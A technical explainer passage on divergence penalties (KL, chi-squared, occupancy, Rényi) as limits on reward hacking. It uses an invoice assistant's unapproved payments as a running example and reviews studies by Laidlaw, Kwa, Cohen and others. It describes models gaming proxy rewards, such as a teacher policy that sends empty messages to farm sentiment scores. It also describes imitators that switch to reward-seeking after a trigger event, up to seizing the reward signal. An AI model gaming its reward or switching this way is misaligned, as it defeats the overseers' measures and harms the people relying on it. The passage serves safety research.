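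They also checked how well the Hellinger distance tracks performance during one training run of the walker. When they trained it by maximizing the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions, both the Hellinger distance and the error on held-out demonstrations tracked the reward closely. When they trained it to minimize squared error instead, the Hellinger distance still tracked the reward well, but some versions with nearly the same held-out error earned very different rewards.

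That is a good result for a measure of average performance, but it doesn't apply to rare harm. The squared Hellinger distance is 0.26 for the assistant's shift to same-day payment but only 0.0009, about 280 times smaller, for the thousandfold rise in unapproved payments.

### The states a policy reaches

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that developers should limit the change in what a policy visits. They use the occupancy measure, which for a state s and action a is:

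μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · mean over trajectories of Σₜ γᵗ · [1 if the policy is in s and takes a at step t, otherwise 0]

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the measure sum to one. A policy's average reward is the reward averaged over μ. Two policies that reach the same situations equally often and act the same way in them earn the same average reward, even if they get there by different routes.

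The main example is a program that gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the patient's health, but the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin. After optimizing the proxy, the program tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy. Its distribution of doses stays close to that of the reference policy, but the patient's typical blood sugar is far outside the healthy range.

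A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference doses vary randomly with a standard deviation of one unit, and the improved policy lowers every dose by 0.1 units on average. The KL divergence is 0.005 nats per dose. After 1,000 doses, the patient has received 100 units less on average, while the standard deviation of the total is only about 32 units. The KL divergence between the two distributions of the total is 5 nats, the same as the trajectory KL.

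Trajectory KL therefore detects drift that a per-dose average hides. But it would also be 5 nats if the policy raised one dose by 0.1 units and lowered the next by 0.1, leaving the total unchanged, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the harmful drift also discourages changes that cancel out. Occupancy distinguishes the two cases because it depends on the patient's resulting blood sugar.

### A bound on the true reward

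Laidlaw and colleagues observe that designers usually choose a proxy because it works for familiar behavior. They call a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the proxy and the true reward can differ without limit. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy does.

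Let G be the improved policy's gain over the reference in true reward and G̃ its gain in the proxy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. Their theorem states:

G ≥ (1/r) · [G̃ − √(1 − r²) · √χ²(μ_π‖μ_ρ)]

Suppose the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8. If the proxy improves by 0.4 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.25, the true reward must improve by at least 0.125. If the proxy improves by 0.5 but the divergence is 1, the lower bound on the true reward's improvement is −0.125, so the policy may be worse than the reference.

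The proof uses the fact that when behavior changes, the average of any quantity can move by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference. If each unapproved payment loses $50,000, the invoice assistant's loss per task has a standard deviation of $50 under the reference. The thousandfold rise in such payments has a chi-squared divergence of about 1, so the average loss can rise by at most about $50 per task, which is about how much it rises in this case.

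The theorem concerns average reward and applies only if the policy avoids anything the reference never does. Its bound also depends on r, which nobody can measure directly when the true reward is unknown. Even when r is known, the bound may be of little use. Laidlaw and colleagues constructed tasks in which a better policy exists but the bound is not above zero for any policy.

They also proved that no penalty on action distributions can provide a similar guarantee, whichever standard divergence it uses and however a developer scales it. In their counterexample, the policy sometimes leaves a good state permanently for a bad one. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, suppose the reference policy leaves with probability 1% at each step and the changed policy with probability 2%. The KL divergence between their actions in the good state is only 0.004 nats, but the good state's share of the discounted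 time spent in the two states falls from a half to a third. The proxy rewards the bad state, so the changed policy gets a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. The two rewards are still correlated overall because they agree often enough in other states.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider the method's worst-case guarantee weak. They train a policy against the least favorable true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting penalty uses χ² − G̃² in place of χ², because the part of the change that raises the proxy also partly raises the true reward. In the example with a guaranteed gain of 0.125, their bound is 0.14. Their method also had better worst-case reward in all five test environments.

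### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments where optimizing the proxy leads to reward hacking:

- In traffic control, cars merge onto a highway. The proxy is average speed, which a car can raise by blocking the on-ramp.
- In pandemic control, a program sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits their political cost.
- Glucose control is the insulin task.
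- In the chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one supplies the true reward.
- In a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs at each method's best penalty strength. Higher numbers are better, and the occupancy columns cover states and actions together.

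| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as action | Same as action |
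| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, however, policies trained with action penalties of any strength did essentially no better than the reference policy. Occupancy penalties greatly improved the result in the glucose task, bringing it close to the −43.4 thousand reached by a policy trained on the true reward.

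The advantage of an occupancy penalty depends on the task, the penalty's strength, and whether it covers states alone or states and actions. In traffic control, a chi-squared penalty on states alone scored −2.18 thousand, worse than either action penalty. In the pandemic task, penalties on states alone did better than those on states and actions. In the glucose task, the chi-squared occupancy penalty beat the reference at strengths from 0.005 to 0.025 but fell well below it at 0.0025 and 0.05. The researchers used the true reward to select the best strength, which a developer with only a proxy reward can't do.

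Chi-squared was more dependable than KL for the chatbot. In a separate comparison, another language model judged the trained chatbot's answers against the reference's. The trained chatbot won 52% to 54% of the time across the five chi-squared runs, but only 12% of the time in the worst KL run.

### Chatbots and agents

The chatbot row has no separate occupancy results because the two kinds of measure coincide for a chatbot that gives a single answer. If the whole answer counts as one action, the only state is the prompt, which the policy can't influence. If each token is an action, the state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the per-token divergences. The per-token mean is smaller than this sum by a factor that grows with the length of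 the answer.

An agent that uses tools also changes things outside its own text. The invoice assistant can reach the same account balance by paying two invoices in either order, or after sending emails with different wording. If the account balance is the state, many trajectories lead to the same state, and the equality no longer holds. Laidlaw and colleagues also list random events, such as an unpredictable reply from a supplier, as a reason for the measures to differ. But if the state includes the complete record of the task, randomness alone does not make them differ, because the probabilities of the replies cancel as they do in the chain rule.

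Merging trajectories into shared states can reduce the KL divergence but never increase it, so a budget on the undiscounted trajectory KL also limits the KL divergence between occupancy measures. Limiting the occupancy divergence directly makes it possible to exempt harmless changes. The assistant could rewrite every email without using any of its budget, as long as the accounts passed through the same states equally often. The developer has to decide what the state includes. If it omits whether somebody approved a payment, the measure can't detect unapproved payments.

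### When the good policy is farther away

Limiting how far a policy can move from a reference policy works best when good behavior is close to the reference. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested what happens when it is not, using four small grid environments. For each environment, they trained a safe policy in a version where hacking was impossible, a hacking policy on the flawed reward, and a good policy on the true reward. They then calculated each policy's flawed reward minus λ times its occupancy divergence from the safe policy, to see whether any positive λ ranked the good policy first.

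Often no suitable λ existed. The table shows the percentage of ten runs in which one did. The researchers turned each trained network into a policy in two ways. A "soft" policy favors actions with higher estimated values, and a "greedy" policy takes the action with the highest estimated value except for occasional random moves.

| Policy and divergence | Box moving | Absent supervisor | Tomatoes | Rocks and diamonds |
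|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, root chi-squared | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy, root chi-squared | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Greedy, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

An invented example shows how this can happen. The safe policy earns 10 points at a distance of 0, the good policy earns 14 at a distance of 2, and the hacking policy earns 30 at a distance of 4. λ must be below 2 to rank the good policy above the safe one and above 8 to rank it above the hacking policy, so no λ does both. In the rocks-and-diamonds environment, where no λ worked, flipping a switch makes each rock worth 10 points instead of −1, while a diamond is worth 1.

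These results do not contradict the theorem, which guarantees a minimum true reward but not the best policy. Opryshko and colleagues also ranked three finished policies and did not train any under the penalty, so an intermediate policy might have scored higher than all three and still improved on the safe one.

The choice of reference policy probably explains much of the difference between the two tomato experiments. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then added 10% random actions, so most of the improvement came from removing those actions. Opryshko and colleagues used a policy from an environment without the flaw, which transferred imperfectly. An invoice assistant that only needs to avoid the staff's slips resembles the easier case, that of Laidlaw and colleagues. An assistant that should reorganize the payment process may have to depart further from the staff's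 behavior than a harmful shortcut would.

Their own method predicts how training would go with and without each new experience whose reward is surprising, and discards the experience if training on it would produce a worse policy by the agent's current estimate. The method performed about as well as training on the true reward. It doesn't use a safe reference policy, but it needs a starting set of experiences without hacking.

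### The cost of estimating occupancy

Occupancy depends on how the environment responds as well as on the two models' probabilities, so developers have to run both policies and estimate the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues do this with a *discriminator*, a neural network trained to tell which policy a state and action came from. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the log-ratio d = ln(μ_π/μ_ρ). Averaging d over the states and actions the improved policy visits gives the KL divergence, and averaging eᵈ − 1 over them gives the chi-squared divergence.

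The policy keeps changing, so the discriminator has to keep learning. In each training round, their program collects new trajectories from both policies, updates the discriminator, subtracts a penalty based on eᵈ from the reward, and then updates the policy. When they checked the discriminator's output in the glucose task, it was close to the exact log-ratio. Errors in this estimate affect the whole method, and Liu and colleagues found that accurate occupancy estimation was crucial for robustness.

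The exponential makes the method unstable because a moderately large error in d can become an enormous error in the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues capped the penalty, and without the cap their training runs failed with numerical errors. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect. When estimating the chi-squared divergence, they also discarded the highest and lowest 1% of values to reduce the influence of outliers.

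These precautions are reasonable for stabilizing training, but they remove the evidence of a rare harm. A sample of 100,000 tasks from the reference model would contain no unapproved payment about nine times out of ten, so the discriminator could learn little about how rare such payments are under that model. Even with a perfect discriminator, almost all of the chi-squared divergence of 1 comes from the one task in a thousand in which the improved policy makes such a payment. Discarding the top 1% of values would remove those tasks and reduce the estimate to about zero.

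## How much a small divergence lets a rare event grow

The trajectory KL of the invoice assistant limits how often it can pay an unapproved account, even if no such payment appears in any sample. A developer can calculate this limit from the divergence and the event's probability under the reference model. The limit is loose. A divergence of 0.01 nats over a whole task is far too small for an observer to notice in one task, but it allows a one-in-a-million event to become 1,600 times as likely.

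### From a divergence to a limit on one event

Let q be the probability that the reference model pays an unapproved account during a task, and let p be the same probability for the improved policy. Each is a sum over many trajectories, because the assistant can make such a payment in many ways. We can bound p by sorting all possible trajectories into those with an unapproved payment and those without, and comparing only how often each group occurs under the two policies.

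As with merging trajectories into shared states, this can't raise the KL divergence. The reason is the log-sum inequality, which holds for any nonnegative numbers aᵢ and bᵢ with totals a and b:

Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ) ≥ a ln(a/b)

Let aᵢ be the improved policy's probability for each trajectory and bᵢ the reference model's. Applying the inequality once to the trajectories with an unapproved payment and once to the rest, and then adding the results, gives:

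p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ trajectory KL

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give the general rule, the data processing inequality. It states that no way of regrouping or processing the outcomes can increase the divergence.

Merging loses information when the policy changes the probabilities of trajectories in the same group by different factors. Suppose half of the reference model's unapproved payments follow a forged email and half follow a typing error. If the improved policy makes such payments in one task in a thousand, but only after forged emails, the trajectory KL is 0.0066 nats, while the merged formula gives 0.0059. The two agree if the policy raises the probability of every trajectory with an unapproved payment by the same factor and lowers the probability of all the others by a common factor. Such a policy exists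 for every budget, so the limit can be reached.

The table shows the largest p that satisfies the inequality, for two values of q.

| Trajectory KL | Largest p if q is one in a million | Largest p if q is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.16% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.47% |
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 4.3% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 39% |

An event that starts out a million times rarer has a worst case only two to three times lower. This is because q enters the formula through its logarithm, which merely doubles between one in a million and one in a trillion. For budgets of a few nats or more, a simpler limit comes close:

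p ≤ (trajectory KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q)

An event with probability q can become certain once the divergence reaches ln(1/q), which is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million event. A larger budget does not limit that event. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018) found the same threshold in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, where they asked how wrong a model of rare failures could be if its parameters were slightly off. Cohen and colleagues used budgets of 10 and 20 nats in their experiments. For a one-in-a-million event, 20 nats is above the threshold, and 10 nats would let the event happen in about three of every four tasks.

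The budget in these formulas covers the whole task, so a divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to enough for the 9.5% in the table. Cohen and colleagues advise developers who fine-tune language models to consider the total divergence rather than the per-token figure.

### The same limit under other measures

Total variation is the largest gap between the two policies' probabilities for any event, so a budget of δ limits p to at most q + δ. For the chi-squared divergence, grouping trajectories by whether the event occurs gives a divergence of (p − q)²/[q(1 − q)] between the groups' probabilities. This can't exceed the full divergence, so solving for p gives the limit in the table. If the likelihood ratio is at most t for every trajectory, summing over the trajectories in which the event occurs shows that p is at most tq.

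The last three columns show how large each budget must be before a one-in-a-million event can reach a given probability.

| Measure | Limit on p | To reach 0.1% | To reach 1% | To reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Solve numerically | 0.006 nats | 0.08 nats | 1.06 nats |
| Total variation, δ | q + δ | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared, C | q + √(Cq(1 − q)) | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Likelihood-ratio cap, t | tq | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

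Budgets in different rows are not directly comparable. A budget of 1 allows the payment in 9.5% of tasks under KL and in 0.1% under chi-squared. The same budget allows any change under total variation and no change as a likelihood-ratio cap.

The *Rényi divergence* puts three of the measures on one scale. It has an adjustable order α, and higher orders give more weight to large probability ratios:

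D_α(π‖ρ) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ π(a)^α ρ(a)^(1−α)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the maximum likelihood ratio. Dupuis and colleagues proved a limit for every order above 1. For a budget of B nats, it works out as:

p ≤ (q · e^B)^((α−1)/α)

With 1 nat and a one-in-a-million event, this gives 0.16% at order 2, 0.007% at order 4 and 0.0003% at infinite order, compared with 9.5% for KL. (The chi-squared formula in the table tightens the figure for order 2 to 0.13%.)

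van Erven and Harremoës show that if a policy always produces an event that has probability q under the reference, but otherwise behaves like the reference, its divergence is ln(1/q) at every order. For smaller increases in the event's probability, the divergence depends on the order. Raising the rate of the unapproved payment from one task in a million to one in a thousand gives a divergence of 0.006 nats under KL, 0.69 at order 2 and 6.9 at infinite order. KL therefore increases very little when a rare harm becomes common enough to matter but is still rare.

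The Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so capping the likelihood ratio at t keeps the KL divergence at or below ln t. Pinsker's inequality then limits total variation to at most √(KL/2), but this bound can be loose. For a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, it gives a total variation of at most 0.07, which would allow the payment in 7% of tasks, while the direct calculation allows only 0.16%.

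Any finite KL budget, unlike a total variation budget, rules out events that are impossible under the reference, which is the protection Cohen and colleagues value. The chi-squared divergence and the ratio cap also provide this protection, and their bounds tighten quickly as q shrinks. The KL bound tightens so slowly that, with a budget of 1 nat, an event with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference could still reach 0.45%.

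### Three policies with the same KL divergence

Best-of-1,000 has a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats for long texts and leads to an unapproved payment in no more than 0.1% of tasks. A developer who knew only the KL divergence would have to allow for a rate as high as 48%. The next table applies the limits to the values that *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* derives for best-of-n.

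| Measure | Value for best-of-1,000 | Largest p this value allows |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.992 | 99% |
| KL divergence | 5.9 nats | 48% |
| Chi-squared | 499 | 2.2% |
| Maximum ratio | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Most of best-of-1,000's divergence comes from avoiding the many drafts with ordinary scores, whereas the policy that reaches 48% diverges only by making unapproved payments more often. Training with a KL penalty would produce this second policy if the score were the same for every task except for a bonus for unapproved payments. With penalty strength β and perfect training, a bonus of 7β raises the rate of unapproved payments to 0.1% of tasks, and a bonus of 14β raises it to 55%.

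Real scores vary for many other reasons, which makes the result less extreme. Suppose the reference model's scores across tasks follow a bell curve, and unapproved payments make up the top-scoring millionth. The perfectly trained policy shifts the whole curve upward, and at 5.9 nats it makes an unapproved payment in about 9% of tasks. A divergence of 5.9 nats can therefore produce unapproved payments in 0.1%, 9% or 48% of tasks, depending on how the score ranks everything else and which method optimizes it.

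The worst case exceeds the bell curve by a larger factor when the budget is small. At 1 nat, the worst case is 9.5% and the bell curve gives 0.04%. At 0.01 nats, the worst case is 0.16%, while the bell curve gives a rise from one payment in a million tasks to two.

### Averaging over prompts

Developers usually define the budget as an average over prompts, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* does. Suppose one task in 100,000 includes an email from someone posing as the chief executive and demanding an immediate transfer. The reference model obeys such an email one time in a million, and the improved policy nearly always obeys. The KL divergence on those tasks is about 14 nats, but it adds only 0.00014 nats to the average.

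The event bound still holds for the company's tasks as a whole. An average divergence of 0.00014 nats keeps unapproved payments below about 50 per million tasks, and in this example there are about 11 per million. But the calculation assumes that prompts keep arriving in the same proportions. A fraudster who discovers the weakness can send the email a hundred times a day, and the assistant will pay nearly every time. The developer cannot detect this risk from the divergence measured on the original mix of prompts.

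With a larger average budget, the problem no longer depends on unusual emails. An average of 1 nat allows a complete departure of this kind on 7% of all prompts.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, instead apply the limit to each prompt separately. With a limit of 0.01 nats per prompt, the assistant would obey at most 0.16% of the impostor's emails, however many arrive. Cohen and colleagues go further and take the maximum divergence over everything the agent might observe during the episode. This suits the invoice assistant better, because the email may arrive mid-task.

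### Catastrophic Goodhart

The event bound limits how often an event happens, but its damage or reward may be so large that even a tiny probability dominates the average. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied this problem for a proxy reward equal to the true utility plus an error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

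How much a small divergence lets a rare event grow depends on the *tail* of the reward, meaning how quickly very high values become rare. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks at least as fast as e^(−kt) for some k > 0. In a heavy-tailed distribution, it shrinks more slowly than every such exponential, as when a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³.

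Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward under the reference is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. They pick a high threshold t and raise the probability that the reward exceeds it to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability rose. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

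The table works this out for c = 10. In each row, the average reward rises by about 10 points or more.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if the tail is 1/t³ | KL if the tail is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000004 nats | 10 nats |

The chi-squared divergence moves in the opposite direction. For the heavy tail, it rises from about 100,000 in the first row to about 100 billion in the last.

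A second theorem covers light tails, where a limit on KL also limits the average reward, and the gain vanishes as the divergence goes to zero. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* shows that when the tails are no heavier than a bell curve's, the gain is at most σ√(2·KL), where σ measures the spread of the reward under the reference policy. With σ equal to 1, a divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the average reward by at most 0.14 points.

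The heavy-tail theorem applies to language models if their reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues show how to turn the reweighted texts into next-token probabilities with an equally small divergence. When the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility is light-tailed, the proxy reward grows without limit while the true utility ends up no higher than the reference policy's, an outcome called *catastrophic Goodhart*.

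In that case people don't get the improvement they hoped for, but the policy does little new harm because it stays so close to the reference. If losses have a heavy tail, however, a tiny divergence could permit an enormous average loss, because the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity. For the invoice assistant, the company's bank balance caps the loss.

Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty raises the true utility without limit if the error and the utility are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the utility has no upper limit. They found a similar difference between light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors for an optimizer that uses no KL penalty and picks at random among outcomes above a threshold score, so a heavy-tailed error can make other methods fail too. Guarantees for the heavy-tailed case remain scarce. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement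 Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves its results for light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

### Testing real reward models

To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly resembled a bell curve. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, but the researchers gave more weight to its scores for Llama's texts because Llama is the more realistic reference.

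A sample of 16,000 texts shows little about outcomes much rarer than one in 16,000. The researchers therefore also searched for token sequences that Starling scores unusually high. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output, and Llama would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1,340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and an average reward only about 0.02 higher. Selecting ordinary texts with high scores would raise the average reward far more at the same divergence.

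This is good evidence that these two models do not allow the arbitrarily high reward at small divergence that the heavy-tail theorem describes. But the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and Kwa and colleagues do not rule out sequences with higher reward. They also expect that future reward signals could be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are. Clipping a reward to a fixed range removes the tail, but a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

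Light tails alone are not enough to keep quality from falling either. It still falls when training optimizes a small reward model too far, which the theorem for light tails and independent errors would not predict. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails, because answers that a reward model greatly overrates tend to have features people dislike.

### What training tends to find

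The worst cases above show which policies a budget permits, but training may not produce them. Unapproved payments are so rare at first that one may never occur during training and be rewarded directly. Training could still make them more common indirectly, for instance by rewarding the assistant for skipping slow approval checks on legitimate invoices.

Kwa and colleagues similarly note that their low-divergence policies are only one family among many with high rewards. They think training with a fixed KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case true utility could also rise.

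They are more pessimistic about a fixed divergence budget, including one enforced by a penalty that adjusts automatically to hit a target. They imagine a policy that can adjust three things: the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is. Once exploits supply most of the reward, making them more extreme raises the reward substantially, and the policy can offset the added divergence by letting the quality of ordinary answers fall back toward the reference policy's level. They consider this outcome likely but did not prove that training reaches it.

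Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of heavy tails by creating them. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on scores from a small reward model and evaluated its answers with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. To make the tail heavier, they raised the absolute value of each training score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign, which preserves the ranking of the answers. With a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising, but the stronger model's score rose at first and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and then leveled off.

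The difference comes from how each penalty converts a score into a probability. Under KL, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its score. At order 2, it grows only in proportion to the score's distance above a threshold, and answers below the threshold get no probability. Zhang and colleagues proved that a fixed Rényi budget limits the gain in average reward for a broad class of heavy tails, but the class excludes tails as heavy as 1/t³. A fixed chi-squared budget limits the gain for that tail too, because the reward still has a finite standard deviation and the √χ² limit on averages applies.

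In a second experiment, the heavy tail came from the reward model's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to find strings of tokens that a reward model overrates. These strings may be nonsense to a reader. A separate reward model's score for the decoded text again rose and then fell under the KL penalty, but it leveled off under the penalties of orders 2 and 4.

Both experiments used the same penalty strength for every order. The Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so higher orders penalized any given policy at least as heavily, which may explain some of the added stability. The experiments also tracked only average scores on a small number of evaluation prompts (128 in the first experiment), so they could not have detected a change in a one-in-a-million event.

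## The gap between people and a model of people

The limits in the previous section start from q, the probability that the reference model pays an unapproved account. The company cares about how often its staff would make such a payment. If the model overestimates this, a policy can stay close to the model and still do things that no member of staff would do.

### What records of behavior can show

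A developer can't compute KL(policy‖people) because it requires the probabilities behind people's choices, and the data contain only the actions they took. Imitation training needs only ρ(a), the model's probability for each recorded action a. The average of −ln ρ(a) over those actions estimates KL(people‖model) plus the entropy of people's choices. The model doesn't affect that entropy, so a lower total means a smaller divergence.

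*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that samples provide much less information about the opposite direction, KL(policy‖people). Without assumptions about how people behave, no method can use N records of their behavior to reliably show that this divergence is greater than ln N, even if the developer knows all of the policy's probabilities. Suppose a second group behaves like the people recorded, except that one time in N they do what the policy would do. The policy's divergence from this second group is at most ln N. But at least a quarter of the time, N records from the second group contain no such exception and look just like records from the first. With a million records, the limit is 13.8 nats, and showing a divergence of 20 nats would take at least 485 million records.

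A budget needs the reverse guarantee, that the divergence is below some figure, and records alone can't provide that either. Suppose the policy pays an unapproved account in one task in a thousand, and 100,000 records of staff work contain no such payment. If the staff make one in every million tasks, these payments contribute 0.006 nats. If the staff never make one, the divergence is infinite. The records are consistent with both. (Classifiers, covered in the next section, can compare samples without any probabilities.)

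### Two small divergences and a large one

If one town is a mile from a second, and the second is a mile from a third, then the first and third are at most two miles apart. Mathematicians call this rule the triangle inequality, and KL divergence doesn't obey it. Cohen and colleagues, in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give a counterexample with two outcomes, which fits the invoice assistant:

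| | Pays an unapproved account | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 100% |
| Reference model | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| Improved policy | 0.5% | 99.5% |

Here KL(people‖model) is 0.005 nats and KL(policy‖model) is zero, but KL(policy‖people) is infinite. It would still be infinite if the 0.5% were any smaller number above zero. Since the policy is identical to the model, the infinite divergence comes entirely from the model's tiny error in imitating people.

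The error also matters when people occasionally make the payment. Suppose staff make it in one in a million tasks, but the model puts the rate at one in a thousand. KL(people‖model) is only about 0.001 nats. A budget of 0.01 nats from this model allows the payment in 0.8% of tasks, compared with 0.16% for an accurate model. A likelihood-ratio cap of 10 allows it in 1% of tasks instead of 0.001%. The cap gives the tightest limit on rare events when the model is accurate, but the limit rises in proportion to the factor by which the model overestimates their rate.

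Limits on likelihood ratios multiply. If the policy is at most 10 times as likely as the model to take any given action, and the model is at most 1,000 times as likely as people to take it, then the policy is at most 10,000 times as likely as people to take it. But ordinary imitation training doesn't limit the ratio between the model and people.

Training would soon correct the model if every task offered a chance to make the payment, because an error of 0.001 nats per task adds up to 100 nats of evidence against the model over 100,000 records. But the records provide no such evidence for a situation that never appears in them.

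### Why a careful imitator leaves room for strange behavior

Cohen and colleagues proved that even an ideal imitator has this weakness in new situations. Their imitator's prediction is a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that might be producing the demonstrator's actions. Shorter programs start with more weight, and each extra bit of length halves it. The weight then shifts toward programs that predict the recorded actions well. This method, called Solomonoff induction, is a mathematical version of Occam's razor.

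Suppose one of the programs predicts the office staff perfectly. A second program is the same except for an added instruction to stop acting like the staff after the first invoice in a new currency and do whatever earns nearly the most reward. The two programs make identical predictions until that invoice arrives, so earlier data cannot favor one over the other. If the instruction takes Δ extra bits, the second program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first.

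The same alteration works for every program that the imitator considers. When the invoice arrives, the altered programs together hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives any reward-seeking course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. From then on:

KL(reward-seeking policy‖imitator) ≤ Δ · ln 2

The extra bits describe the triggering event, the reward, and a search for actions that earn it, along with a technical term for how much reward to aim for. If they came to 20 bits, the switch would add at most 13.9 nats of divergence in total, however long the policy ran afterwards.

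The policy can imitate the staff until a suitable event occurs, saving its budget for the switch. Such events keep occurring, because some later task always has a number that is easy to describe. More training data will include some of these simple events, but Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Collecting far more data therefore barely raises the budget a developer can safely allow.

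The proof doesn't depend on how safe the demonstrators are. Cohen and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that earning nearly the most reward is harmful, and earlier work supports this assumption. They have in mind an agent that could get the most reward by seizing control of the reward signal.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same weakness in a real system using Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral was the reference model and also played a student, while the improved policy played the teacher. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores. Each conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

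The teacher had a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. At each token, its network set the fraction of the remaining budget to use. A program then mixed the network's probabilities with Mixtral's in the proportion that used that amount.

The teacher learned to send empty messages. The student often sent empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Empty replies take up few tokens, so the teacher could collect this score many times in one conversation. Most of the teacher's divergence from Mixtral came from the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral also predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher could also switch from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. With a limit of 10 nats, it was less successful at keeping the conversation empty.

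Cohen and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 82.3% | 85.7% |

They also retrained the teachers for conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets. This halved the average divergence per token but didn't make the teachers behave more like Mixtral. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because the longer conversation gave the teacher more time after the switch, when empty replies added little divergence.

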